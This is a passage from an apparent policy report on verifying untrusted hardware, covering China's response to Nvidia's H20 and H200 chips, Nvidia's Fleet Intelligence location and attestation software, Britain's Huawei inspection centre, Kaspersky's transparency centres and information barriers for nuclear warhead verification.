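Chen favoured a political explanation. The CAC had allowed Chinese companies to buy the H20 for well over a year, then summoned Nvidia days after trade talks in Stockholm and two weeks after Washington lifted its block on the chip. Chen thought the government was showing a domestic audience that it could stand up to the United States, and reminding Washington that China could walk away from a deal. The timing fits this explanation well, but it also fits the possibility that the CAC was responding to the Chip Security Act and the AI Action Plan.

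Bargaining explains much less of what happened in 2026. Trump had allowed exports of the H200, a far better chip than the H20, and Beijing still blocked most imports for months. Chinese negotiators might have been holding out for Blackwell chips or for weaker controls on chipmaking equipment. But if the aim was to get more American technology, leaving 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong meant going without a large supply of it.

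The evidence for a real security concern is stronger than Nvidia's supporters might expect. The August notices were strictest about government and national security work, which is where a cautious official would start. Chen also reported that people close to the CAC worried that the United States might one day threaten China by disabling Nvidia chips remotely. They could fear such overreach even if the H20 contained nothing suspicious in 2025. The regulator's public accusation about existing backdoors may have been a poor statement of this more reasonable worry.

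A later purchase fits the security explanation less well. A Chinese university with deep ties to the People's Liberation Army bought H200s in October 2026, according to procurement records in AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). Chinese security officials would have had good reason to stop the purchase if they believed Nvidia's chips contained American backdoors. But one university's decision doesn't show what the CAC believed, and researchers may have planned to keep the chips off outside networks.

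A larger Reuters review, published by AsiaOne as *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026), examined more than 150 procurement notices, investment plans, contracts and company disclosures. It also found Chinese projects worth over 23 billion yuan (more than $3 billion) that relied on restricted Nvidia chips such as the H100, H200 and H800. The buyers included universities and ventures with local government backing. One project in the northwestern province of Gansu was due to install thousands of chips before the end of the year, though it was unclear whether they had arrived.

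The total includes not only chips but also buildings and power systems, and it counts planned investments as well as finished data centres. Reuters could not establish how the restricted hardware had reached its users. Local developers may also have cared more about getting good chips than about Beijing's warnings. Still, many of these plans were in documents available to Chinese regulators as well as reporters. If the central government had considered Nvidia's chips an urgent danger, it would probably have done more to stop publicly backed projects from seeking them.

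Support for domestic chipmakers explains the widest range of China's actions. Feng (2026) reported in *Game-changer?* that companies had to explain why they needed Nvidia's product instead of a Chinese one when officials relaxed the H200 restrictions in July 2026. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai export-controls lawyer, said that Chinese chips were unlikely to fill the country's shortage of computing power in the near term. Other analysts described the limited imports as a way to ease the shortage while domestic companies improved their products. None of these reports mentions a security inspection or firmware change as a condition of approval.

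The complaints in state media also fit this explanation. Yuyuan Tantian called the H20 "neither environmentally friendly, nor advanced, nor safe", and the first two complaints have nothing to do with backdoors. The rule that kept most H200s outside the mainland would leave more room for Huawei's chips in mainland data centres, but it would do little to prevent spying, since a compromised chip could leak a Chinese company's data from Malaysia as easily as from Shanghai.

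Industrial policy had already changed the market. The brokerage Bernstein estimated that Nvidia had 66% of China's AI chip market in 2024 and forecast 54% for 2025, according to Sun (2025). Bernstein expected China to meet 55% of its own demand for AI chips by 2027. The research firm IDC put Nvidia's share of shipments at 34% in the first half of 2026, although Huang had said in 2025 that the company's share had fallen from 95% to zero. These figures measure different things, and Huang was describing what Nvidia could sell directly. Together they suggest that Nvidia was quickly losing market share but many Chinese customers still wanted its chips.

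The security and industrial motives overlap, and Beijing has never had to choose between them. A kill switch would be much more dangerous to a country that got 95% of its AI chips from Nvidia than to one that got 34%. Limiting imports therefore reduces the harm Washington could do by disabling chips, even if nobody inspects them. Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times gave both motives for the delays.

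On balance, the evidence suggests that China's government sincerely dislikes depending on American chips, but that it had no proof of a backdoor in the H20 and cared more about its own chip industry than about the specific charge against Nvidia. If so, an open design or a joint inspection could address the CAC's stated complaint without persuading Beijing to allow unlimited imports. These measures would have more effect on buyers in countries without a domestic chipmaker like Huawei. Those countries have similar reasons to distrust an American holder of the chips' keys, but less to gain from keeping Nvidia out.

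## Nvidia's optional location software

Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*. Chinese regulators had summoned the company over the H20 four months earlier. Customers would choose whether to install the software, which Nvidia released in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence and offers free to owners of its data-centre chips. Unlike the licensing schemes, Fleet Intelligence is a working product with some published code, so outsiders can check several of Nvidia's claims about it.

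Nvidia first described the software as a way to keep large data centres running well. It said the software would give early warnings of overheating, power spikes and failing parts, and did not mention smuggling or export controls. Reuters had revealed the location function a day earlier, after Nvidia demonstrated it privately for some months, according to the Reuters text in Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025).

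### What the software collects

The customer installs an agent, a small program that runs in the background on each server. Nvidia's notes on the code say it uses less than 100 megabytes of memory and under 1% of the server's processor time. It gathers:

- each AI chip's power use, temperature, clock speed, memory use and errors, and how busy the chip is;
- the server's use of its ordinary processor, memory, disks and network;
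- details of the drivers, the fast network links and the containers (the packages in which operators run programs).

The agent sends these readings to a cloud service run by Nvidia, where the customer can view them on a dashboard. Nvidia says the agent collects only data about the state of the machines, which would exclude the customer's files and AI models. But the readings reveal far more than a ping would. A year of power and utilisation figures could show when a company began a large training run, how many chips it used and how much of its capacity sat idle. Nvidia also says in its release post that the service will continuously gather anonymous fault data from all its users to help predict failures.

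The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *輝達防走私新武器 10萬顆GPU可驗位置*, cites TechCrunch as saying that the tool does not send data directly to Nvidia. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's release post, which describes a stream of readings to the company's own cloud. Nvidia is the better source on where the data go. Owners can instead have the agent write its readings to a local file, which a cautious company could use to examine a sample before connecting any servers, or send them to a compatible server that someone else runs.

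### How the service infers location

The software estimates a chip's location from the delay in messages between the customer's system and Nvidia's servers. The estimate is about as precise as ordinary internet location services, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*. That would usually be enough to identify a country but not a building.

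The software's value to enforcers depends on whether the chip itself or only the agent answers those messages. The pings that the Chip Security Act would allow rely on a timed reply signed by the chip itself. Nvidia's release post describes the chip signing a report on its firmware but doesn't mention a timed signature. If only the agent answered the timed messages, a smuggler could run it on a server in Singapore and have it fetch signed firmware reports from a chip in Shenzhen. The firmware check normally happens once a day, so nobody would notice an extra 40 milliseconds. Nvidia could prevent this by timing the chip's own signature. It may already do so, since Reuters reported that the software would use the chips' confidential computing features, which include the necessary keys.

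### How Nvidia checks the firmware

Fleet Intelligence also uses attestation to check that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware. The agent sends the chip's signed measurements to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service, which compares them with a Reference Integrity Manifest, a file of expected values that Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware. The customer's dashboard then shows whether the chip passed or failed.

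Fleet Intelligence attests only Blackwell chips and their successor, Vera Rubin. Chips from the previous generation, Hopper, can only send health readings. This is a serious gap, because the H100, H200, H800 and H20 are all Hopper chips, and the first three are the restricted models that Reuters found in Chinese procurement records. Anyone may modify the agent's published code, so a dishonest owner could make it report Hopper chips that were no longer in the building. The older Ampere chips can't use the service, although Nvidia told Reuters in 2025 that it was examining options for them.

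Nvidia says the check ensures that firmware is up to date and hasn't been tampered with. If the service treats old firmware as a failure, an owner who declined an update out of distrust could look like one who had tampered with a chip. A failed check wouldn't stop the chip from working, but it could matter a lot if an export inspector read the results.

### What outsiders can inspect

Nvidia published the agent's source code so that outsiders could audit it. The rest of the system is mostly closed.

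| Part | What an outsider can check | What a customer must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Its source code, its changes and the readings it produces | That Nvidia built the ready-made copy from the published code, unless the customer compiles a copy |
| Supporting tools on the server | The network traffic they produce | The contents of a package that Nvidia labels proprietary |
| Chip firmware and keys | The signature on the chip's report | That the firmware has no hidden functions and nobody has copied the keys |
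| Attestation service | The pass or fail result | That Nvidia compares the values honestly and the approved firmware is harmless |
| Cloud service | The customer's own dashboard and reports | Who else sees the readings, and how long Nvidia keeps them |

A customer who had read all of the agent's code would still be running some supporting code that they could not read. The release post lists Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager among the open-source projects that the agent uses, but Nvidia's installation guide requires a version with "proprietary" in its name. The customer also has to install the software with full administrator rights.

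The agent's open code partly addresses the fear of concealment, because a hidden feature would be easier to find. It can also help protect against break-ins, since customers can see flaws and check the fixes, though publishing the code doesn't prevent the flaws. For example, Nvidia's release notes record a fix for a flaw that might have let someone insert commands into the agent's database through an ordinary request. The same notes list a new function for sending inventory and attestation data to a server, so customers can also see when the agent gains new functions.

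Publishing the code does much less to address overreach, because Nvidia can use the same readings for a new purpose without changing the code. It does nothing to address exemption, because Nvidia decides in its terms of sale who has to run the agent.

### Testing the claim that it is read-only

Nvidia says the agent only reads information and cannot change a server's configuration. Anyone can check this in the published code, and hiding a command there would be reckless. The company also said its servers could not write data back to the chip. The code is good evidence for this claim too, because it shows what the agent does with any message it receives.

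In the same statements, Nvidia said that its chips contain no feature that would let it or anyone else disable them remotely. Because this claim is about the chips, inspecting the agent's code can't show whether it is true. An owner could disconnect some servers, remove the agent and see whether the chips kept working. If they did, Fleet Intelligence would not be a licence of the kind Petrie proposed. But the test could not rule out a hidden command that nobody had yet sent, or a shutdown function in a later firmware update.

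Nvidia's statement that its chips have no "hardware tracking technology" is also less reassuring than it appears, because software can track a chip using keys that Nvidia put in it for other purposes.

"Backdoor" is a poor description of the optional service because the owner knows about it, installs it and can remove it. Nvidia's access to the machine can fairly be called "read-only", but that does not limit what Nvidia can do with the readings. According to TechSpot, Nvidia could see a chip in a forbidden region but would have no technical way to deactivate it. The company could, however, refuse to sell the owner more chips.

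### Optional and compulsory reporting

TechSpot also thought an optional tool was unlikely to do much against smuggling, since operators could decline it. By December 2025, American prosecutors had charged smuggling rings with trying to get more than $160 million worth of Nvidia chips into China. Such groups would almost certainly decline to report where the chips were, using the same right to refuse that reassures honest customers.

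If reporting is compulsory, a chip's failure to report is stronger evidence that it was smuggled. Suppose a region has 100,000 chips, and smugglers have taken 2,000 of them, none of which report. If reporting is optional and 70% of the other 98,000 report, 31,400 chips don't report, and about 6% of those are smuggled. If reporting is compulsory and 2% of the other 98,000 miss a check because of repairs or network faults, 3,960 chips don't report, and about half of those are smuggled. Nvidia already visits customers after delivery to check that chips are where they should be, and compulsory reporting would give it a much better idea of where to go.

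The burden falls on honest owners, who can no longer protect themselves by refusing. They have to send the readings, accept whatever use Nvidia makes of them and explain any gaps. Nvidia could reduce this burden by letting neoclouds meet the requirement with a location check alone and leaving the rest of the service optional. To check for smuggling, it needs to know which chip replied and roughly where it was, but not the chip's temperature or the traffic on the customer's network.

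Nvidia moved in stages towards making the software mandatory. In early November 2026 it was requiring computing companies in Southeast Asia to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which cited Bloomberg. Companies could still refuse to register if they did without partner status. The rule for all foreign neoclouds followed at the end of the month.

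Smugglers could still get around that rule. Nvidia did not mention in its announcement requiring the tool for universities, resellers or companies that buy chips for their own use, so a smuggler could pose as one of those. A smuggler could also buy chips inside the United States, where the requirement doesn't apply. At the time of the announcement, the service covered only about 100,000 chips, fewer than the largest data centres hold. Location checks can't catch Chinese companies that rent chips remotely, so Nvidia is addressing that problem by applying new American rules on remote access.

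### Reactions in China and Southeast Asia

Chinese officials do not appear to have commented publicly on Fleet Intelligence. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) published a fairly neutral report, *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026). The headline described 100,000 chips as under monitoring, but in the text Phoenix cautioned against thinking of the tool as a built-in GPS tracker or a remote shutdown system. Phoenix also noted that Nvidia had not given a start date or said whether the rule would cover equipment already in use, which some companies bought while the software was optional.

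One commercial website is weak evidence of official opinion. The Cyberspace Administration had objected to both tracking and shutdown in 2025, so it could object to the compulsory version on the same grounds. Read literally, the new rule would also require neoclouds in China to send detailed readings from their servers to an American company. Nvidia had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China two weeks earlier, so the question may not arise soon.

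Some companies selling in Southeast Asia seem willing to accept the tool if it gets them chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a regional hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin said the company would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval. He was less happy with the American rules on remote access, which require licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. He supported extra safeguards but worried about "vilifying an entire region" and said honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance.

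This is one American supplier's view, and customers' willingness to install the software is weak evidence of trust. Nvidia has a great deal of leverage over Asian buyers. In July 2026 it kept a list of approved customers in Asia that left out more than half of its existing ones, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia builds a white list*. A company that hopes to stay on such a list can't easily refuse a monitoring tool, even if it distrusts American intelligence agencies.

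Nvidia now describes the software very differently than it did in December 2025. In the November 2026 announcement, the company called it technology to combat smuggling and diversion, and Huang told the Senate in written testimony that Nvidia had developed and deployed it to help detect and prevent smuggling. According to 林, Huang conceded at the 3 December hearing that no company could stop smuggling alone and promised that Nvidia would share information with the US government.

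That promise matters more to a foreign buyer than anything in the agent's code. Nvidia says in its announcement that customers will use the tool to verify their chips for American audits, which suggests that they will present the evidence themselves. But Nvidia has the readings on its servers and could also pass them to officials without involving the customer. The company could make the arrangement less threatening by listing the data it would hand over and telling customers whenever it handed any over, unless a court forbade it.

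## Britain's inspection of Huawei equipment

From 2010, vetted British staff could read the source code of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, test its products and report their findings to the government. This was much fuller access than Nvidia's customers have, since they can read the code of the Fleet Intelligence agent but not the firmware of the chips it monitors. Here it was a Western government that distrusted the supplier, and it published the results in unusual detail.

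### The centre in Banbury

Huawei became prominent in Britain in 2004, when it won work on a major upgrade of BT's network. It later sold equipment to most of the other large phone companies. In 2010 it agreed with the government to open the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned the centre and paid for all of it, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015*.

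The inspectors were Huawei employees, but they had to be British nationals with the security clearance that members of the intelligence services need. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sponsored their clearances, and their main duty was to meet the agency's requirements. Andy Hopkins, who ran the centre until 2015, had spent 40 years at GCHQ. GCHQ's cyber security arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), later took over its role.

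Huawei was supposed to deliver source code within 30 days of the inspectors' request and hardware within 12 weeks, though it was sometimes late. The inspectors tested some products alone and others in the context of a phone company's network. The centre had 25 staff in 2014 and 38 by the end of 2018. Recruitment was difficult, partly because some new employees resigned when they saw the vetting questionnaire.

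Huawei paid the centre's inspectors, which created an obvious conflict of interest. In 2013 a parliamentary committee called for GCHQ to have a stronger role, and early in 2014 the government created an Oversight Board. A senior GCHQ official chaired it and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The other members came from government departments, BT, Vodafone, Huawei and the centre. The Board checked that the centre was competent and independent, but did not inspect equipment itself. It reported each year to the prime minister's National Security Adviser. If its members disagreed, GCHQ had the final say.

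The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year and found only minor problems. For example, Huawei's British managers had been setting the inspectors' bonuses without consulting the centre's management. The Board's reports are better evidence of independence than the audits, because all its members, including Huawei executives, approved them despite their very harsh criticism of the company.

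### Why reading source code proves little

Software reaches a phone mast in a different form from the one inspectors read:

1. Huawei's programmers write source code, which other programmers can read.
2. A compiler and other build tools turn the source code into a binary, the machine instructions that the equipment runs. The tools may also add components from other companies.
3. Huawei sends the source code to Banbury and the binary to the phone companies.
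4. The inspectors read the source code and look for flaws or hidden functions.
5. The phone companies install the binary.

This process does not prove that the binary came from the source code in Banbury. Huawei could send the inspectors clean code and build its products from a different version, deliberately or by mistake. Its digital signature on the binary would show only that Huawei had approved it. The build tools could also be malicious. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that would insert a backdoor into programs whose source code contained no trace of it.

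Binary equivalence is proof that the software running on a device came from the source code that inspectors read. The inspectors establish it by building the product themselves from that source code, using tools they have examined, and comparing the result with Huawei's binary. The two can differ in harmless ways, such as a recorded build date, but the inspectors must be able to explain every difference.

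This is practical only if the build is repeatable, meaning the same code and tools always produce essentially the same result. Suppose two builds without a backdoor differ in 10,000 places because the compiler behaves unpredictably. A backdoor might add only one more difference, and the inspectors might have to explain the other 10,000 to find it.

A successful match shows that the inspectors' findings apply to the equipment in use, but not that the software is good.

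### The attempt to match Huawei's software

The centre first tried to establish binary equivalence in 2011. The attempt failed because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the source code for the features that British companies had bought. The Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) says that Huawei promised the full code in December 2016. Huawei had sent new packages for all the products by the end of 2017, and the inspectors found more code in every one than before.

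For years, the inspectors had been reading an incomplete version of the software, and they couldn't match it to the equipment in use. Yet the Board concluded in 2015 that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that any risks to national security "have been sufficiently mitigated", and it repeated those words in *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017). The inspectors had found real flaws in that time, but the Board's conclusion went well beyond what their evidence could support.

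The Board changed its verdict in its *Annual Report 2018*, saying it could offer "only limited assurance" that the risks were under control. Its main reasons were that nobody could trace the software in British networks back to the code in Banbury, and that Huawei was relying on outside software whose makers would stop supporting it in 2020, before many of the products containing it were due to be retired.

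| Year of work | Product evaluations | Progress on binary equivalence | The Board's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 5 | None shown | Risks sufficiently mitigated |
| 2017 | 27 | One product had a repeatable build, but no phone company had installed it | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | Checks on the pilot products unfinished | Limited assurance; no material progress by Huawei |
| 2019 | 42 | Eight builds verified | Limited assurance; limited progress |
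| 2020 | 24 | Eight builds met expectations | Specific faults repaired; no overall improvement in quality |

Huawei and the centre began with four pilot products. They made a repeatable build of one, which handled broadband connections, but British companies couldn't install it because it depended on versions of other software they didn't have. The Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) attributes the trouble with all four to Huawei's build process. The computers Huawei used to build software contained leftovers from earlier builds. Some tools were long out of date, and some gave different results from the same code. Two components could have the same version number but significantly different contents.

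The centre and the NCSC decided that Huawei would do better to redesign the whole process than to keep fixing one product at a time. By the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight builds, so inspectors could be confident that they had read the code in those products. But this was a special project for Britain, not part of how Huawei normally made software, and the NCSC doubted that it would last. Huawei promised that from December 2020 it would provide binary equivalence for official releases of all the network products it sold in Britain.

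Binary equivalence was therefore possible, but it took eight years to reach even this stage with a mostly cooperative supplier. A chip designer that wanted outsiders to check its firmware would have much less work to do if it made its builds repeatable from the start.

### The number and kind of defects

The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to phone companies in 2018, and significantly more in 2019. The NCSC attributed the increase to better inspection and some especially bad components, not to a further decline in Huawei's work. Many of the flaws were basic and serious, including standard passwords, weak encryption and errors that would let an outsider crash the equipment.

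The 2019 report describes the software of one 4G base station, the equipment that connects mobile phones to the network. The software contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a free and widely used encryption library, in four versions, and 304 partial copies from 14 versions. Anyone repairing a flaw in one copy would have had to find and repair the others. The next major version of the software had only six complete copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

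The inspectors also looked at how the base station handled memory. Unlike safe functions, unsafe ones copy data without checking that it will fit in the space available, so an attacker may be able to take over a program by sending it too much. On one circuit board that dealt with outside traffic, the inspectors counted about 1,200 direct uses of unsafe functions for copying or formatting data, roughly one in eight of all direct uses of copying and formatting functions. Huawei's own rules prohibited many of these unsafe functions. In places, programmers had kept the name of a safe function but redefined it to run an unsafe one. The Board suspected that some programmers were "actively working to hide bad coding practice".

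Huawei accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its software. The Board was unimpressed because it had seen a budget but no detailed plan, and because similar promises since 2012 had produced no visible improvement. Huawei did repair many individual faults when the inspectors pointed them out. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the phone companies had also replaced or updated 17% of the circuit boards that used an outdated operating system, and they replaced or updated another 35% in 2020.

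The Board's limited assurance verdict meant that the centre could not promise to keep the long-term risks under control while Huawei worked this way, not that British networks had become less secure. The inspectors knew the equipment's faults so well that phone companies could plan around them, and the NCSC regarded the discoveries as a sign that the system was working.

Inspection therefore did more to prevent break-ins than to expose hidden backdoors, even though suspicion of the Chinese state had prompted it. It uncovered hundreds of weaknesses that criminals or any country's spies could have used. Huawei took a risk by allowing it. The centre normally told Huawei about a flaw at the same time as the NCSC and the phone companies, but it could withhold the details from Huawei for a time if the flaw was of national importance, and it did so in 2019. For a while, the NCSC, which is part of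 a British intelligence agency, knew more than Huawei did about a serious weakness in Huawei's equipment. Nvidia would have a similar worry if Chinese inspectors examined chips that American companies also use.

### Whether the defects were deliberate

The NCSC believed that the defects it had found were the result of poor engineering rather than Chinese state interference. The pattern of flaws supports this view. A spy agency would probably want a few hidden weaknesses that only it could use, whereas Huawei's mistakes were spread throughout its products and anyone who found them could exploit them. The NCSC also had little reason to protect Huawei's reputation, having spent years criticising its work.

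Still, the NCSC's opinion covered only the flaws that inspectors had found. An intelligence agency that learned of an ordinary mistake could exploit it as easily as a deliberate backdoor, and with less risk of embarrassment. A deliberate backdoor is also easier to hide in a badly organised product. When programmers disguise unsafe functions to satisfy their managers, inspectors have more trouble noticing one disguised for a malicious purpose.

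In a statement published by Huawei (2019), its rotating chairman, Guo Ping, said the Board's 2019 report confirmed that the company's equipment had no backdoors. The report could not have confirmed this, because the Board said in it that it was not possible to be confident that the inspectors had examined the code running in British networks. Huawei could fairly have said that years of unusually close inspection had produced no public evidence of a backdoor. That is better evidence than Nvidia's denial, because the inspectors had a real chance of finding one.

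### Why Britain removed Huawei from 5G

In January 2020 Britain decided to restrict Huawei but not ban it. The NCSC (2020) advised phone companies to keep "high risk vendors" out of the most sensitive parts of their networks, such as those that control traffic and check customers' identities. These vendors could supply at most 35% of the equipment in the outer parts of 5G and full-fibre networks. The NCSC classed Huawei as high risk because of its large market share, the poor quality of its engineering, American sanctions, Chinese cyber attacks on Britain, and a 2017 Chinese intelligence law under which Beijing could order the company to harm British interests.

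On 14 July 2020 the government reversed its position and said phone companies would have to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and remove what they had by the end of 2027. The main change since January was a US rule of 15 May 2020, which stopped chipmakers anywhere in the world from using controlled American technology to make chips that Huawei had designed, unless they had a US licence. Sanctions in May 2019 had restricted the American parts that Huawei could buy. Huawei said it had anticipated those sanctions and stockpiled parts, which gave it time to redesign its products, often with its own components.

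The NCSC said in its analysis of the rule that Huawei had two realistic ways to continue. It could redesign its products around other companies' processors, but this would be risky and Washington could easily block it too. Or it could develop chips without American tools, which would normally take decades. In the second case, the centre would have had to inspect unfamiliar tools as well as the products made with them. The NCSC thought that gaining confidence in the new equipment would be extremely hard and perhaps impossible.

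The rule also threatened the inspections directly. The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was under American sanctions, so Huawei might not have been allowed to send it new products or designs. According to the Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), the centre moved into a separate company on 1 November 2020 so that it could keep working, though Huawei still indirectly owned that company.

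The sanctions explain the timing of the ban much better than the inspection results do. When ministers chose in January 2020 to let Huawei stay, they already had the damning reports of 2018 and 2019. The Board published its next report in September, too late to affect the decision. When an MP asked what had changed, the digital secretary, Oliver Dowden, cited the American sanctions, according to Parallel Parliament's *UK Telecommunications* (2020).

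The inspections mattered less directly, by showing that Huawei struggled to produce secure software even under normal conditions, so the NCSC had little faith in a hurried redesign. Politics probably contributed too. The Council on Foreign Relations also pointed to the Covid-19 pandemic and China's crackdown in Hong Kong.

Britain's treatment of older equipment also suggests that it was not reacting to the discovery of a backdoor. The NCSC advised against quickly removing all Huawei equipment, because replacing so much at once would be more dangerous than keeping it. It also allowed Huawei to keep supplying fibre equipment for a time, since Nokia was the only other established supplier. A buyer with few alternatives may accept a supplier it distrusts, as many of Nvidia's customers do.

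American export rules could disrupt any similar arrangement for AI chips. If Nvidia agreed to let a Chinese laboratory inspect its designs, it would almost certainly need the US government's permission to send them, and a later administration could withdraw that permission.

### Future updates and legal orders

A match between source code and binary applies to only one version of the software. The NCSC wanted the centre to examine each relevant product at least once every two years. If a phone company installed a new version every six months, inspectors working to that minimum would see only one version in four. In 2019, inspectors also had to examine five versions of Huawei's 5G base station for four phone companies.

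One of Huawei's repairs that year showed why updates need fresh inspection. The centre had found critical flaws in equipment for home and office connections. Huawei fixed them on time, but the fix added a command that switched off some of the product's other defences. The NCSC blamed carelessness, though the same change in another company's update could have been an attack.

Britain could have required phone companies to install only the software versions that inspectors had matched and approved. This would have made a malicious update much harder to deliver, but also delayed urgent fixes. The approach could suit AI chips better than phone networks, because many buyers use the same chip model and could share the results of one inspection.

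In 2017, American agencies began removing antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company, from government computers. To reassure people who feared its updates, Kaspersky opened a "transparency centre" in Zurich the next year, and later several others. Governments and business customers could review its source code and updates there, and rebuild the software to check that it matched the public version. Huawei's inspectors had struggled for years to do the same with Huawei's software.

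This did not satisfy the US government. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States and, from 29 September, from updating existing US copies. The department argued mainly that Moscow could compel Kaspersky to hand over customers' data, send them malicious software or withhold updates. This argument did not require finding a backdoor, and Kaspersky complained that the decision rested on theoretical concerns. Shortly before the deadline, many American customers found that Kaspersky's software had removed itself and installed another company's antivirus program. The replacement was not malicious, but some users said they had received no clear warning, and the episode showed how much a supplier can change on customers' computers through updates.

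From China's point of view, the Commerce Department's argument would apply equally to Nvidia, because American law could compel the company to sign new firmware or stop supporting a customer. But antivirus software is an extreme case because it needs constant updates and can access nearly everything on a computer. The owner of an AI chip can wait much longer between updates, which leaves more time to inspect each release.

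Britain dealt with the danger of legal orders mainly by limiting its dependence on Huawei. The January 2020 rules kept the company away from the most sensitive equipment and required a second supplier for the rest. In July the NCSC recommended that Britain develop the ability to maintain its existing Huawei equipment without the company's help. A country that buys AI chips could similarly divide its purchases between suppliers and keep spare chips. Maintaining the firmware on its own would be harder, because the chips would reject any fix the designer hadn't signed.

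## Methods for checking hardware built by a rival

Britain's inspectors examined Huawei's software much more closely than the processors that ran it. Matching source code to a binary shows which instructions a processor receives, but a hardware trojan could make the processor do something else. Nuclear arms control researchers have worked on this problem the longest, spending more than thirty years looking for a measuring device that both the owner of a warhead and a foreign inspector could trust. More recently, chip security researchers have tested how well a microscope can reveal changes to a chip.

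### Why both sides distrust a warhead detector

Before a country dismantles a warhead under a treaty, inspectors need to confirm that it is real. Nuclear weapons give off gamma rays and neutrons that a detector can recognise. But a full reading would also reveal how much plutonium or uranium the weapon contains and how its designers arranged the material, which every nuclear power keeps secret. An information barrier is a system that takes the sensitive reading, analyses it out of sight and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail.

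When a measuring device is used to inspect a warhead, the host, who owns the warhead, must be sure that the device leaks nothing. The inspector must be sure that the result comes from a real measurement and that the host can't change it with a hidden switch. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) calls the host's check certification and the inspector's check authentication. Either check is fairly easy alone, but the two conflict because each side wants to be the last to examine the device before its use, and because a host will not let a foreigner open a device that has just measured a warhead.

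In the early 2000s, Americans showed visiting Russian inspectors a detector's green light as confirmation that some weapon components were real. One of the Russians said the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery, according to Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* (2019). A foreign government that receives a passing result from Nvidia's attestation service has a similar reason to doubt it.

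The problem is easier when the reading contains no secrets. Under START, a treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, inspectors brought their own radiation detectors. The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, which handled the treaty's practical details, required them to give the host one of each item to buy or examine before the first inspection with that equipment. The host could also partly take apart the detectors that arrived for an inspection, without damaging them. Under the later New START treaty, Russia examined a new American detector for 30 days before approving it, according to Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections*.

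Those detectors only had to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear, so the host had little to hide. Inspectors have never had an equivalent detector for warheads. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) notes that New START has expired, leaving no nuclear arms control agreement in force anywhere.

### Designing a device together

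In 2007 Britain and Norway began jointly developing an information barrier, the first time a country with nuclear weapons and a country without them had worked together on this kind of research. Britain could not legally teach Norway anything about weapon design, so the team started with cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that stood in for plutonium. The UK government explained that this let both sides discuss every technical problem freely. The team first tested two prototypes in the field in June 2009, during an exercise at a mock dismantlement site in Norway (UK-Norway Initiative, 2010).

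A later version measured real plutonium:

1. A detector records the gamma rays coming from the object.
2. A battery-powered box of electronics uses them to estimate the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240. Weapons contain plutonium with an unusually high share of plutonium-239.
3. The box compares the ratio with a threshold that both countries have agreed on.
4. The inspector sees whether the object passed, but not the ratio itself.

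The team tried this in 2012 on samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland. They also wrote the software twice, in Ada and in assembly code, to learn which version an inspector could check more easily. Ada is easy for people to read but needs a compiler. Assembly code is harder to read but much closer to what the chip runs, so less can go wrong in translation.

Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes the box the two countries built as a research tool that would be difficult to use in a real inspection. They had agreed on the whole design, but they used ordinary commercial components. An inspector would still have had to trust the makers of those components or find a way to check that nobody had swapped one for an altered copy.

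Inspectors' trust in a measurement also depends on the building around the device. In a 2010 exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, British staff played the hosts and Norwegians played the inspectors. The hosts withheld the building's plans and would not discuss how they had made the warhead containers. The inspectors couldn't tell whether the hosts might "spoof" the measurement and never settled on an inspection strategy, even though the two countries were friendly and no real secrets were at stake.

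The United States and Russia worked on a system called AVNG, which would have checked whether an object contained plutonium, whether the plutonium was of the right type and whether there was enough of it. Russia was to be the host, so Russian experts developed the information barrier. The Americans insisted on joint measurements of plutonium samples with known properties to check that the system gave correct results. In the early years the experts met twice a year and spoke by telephone every month.

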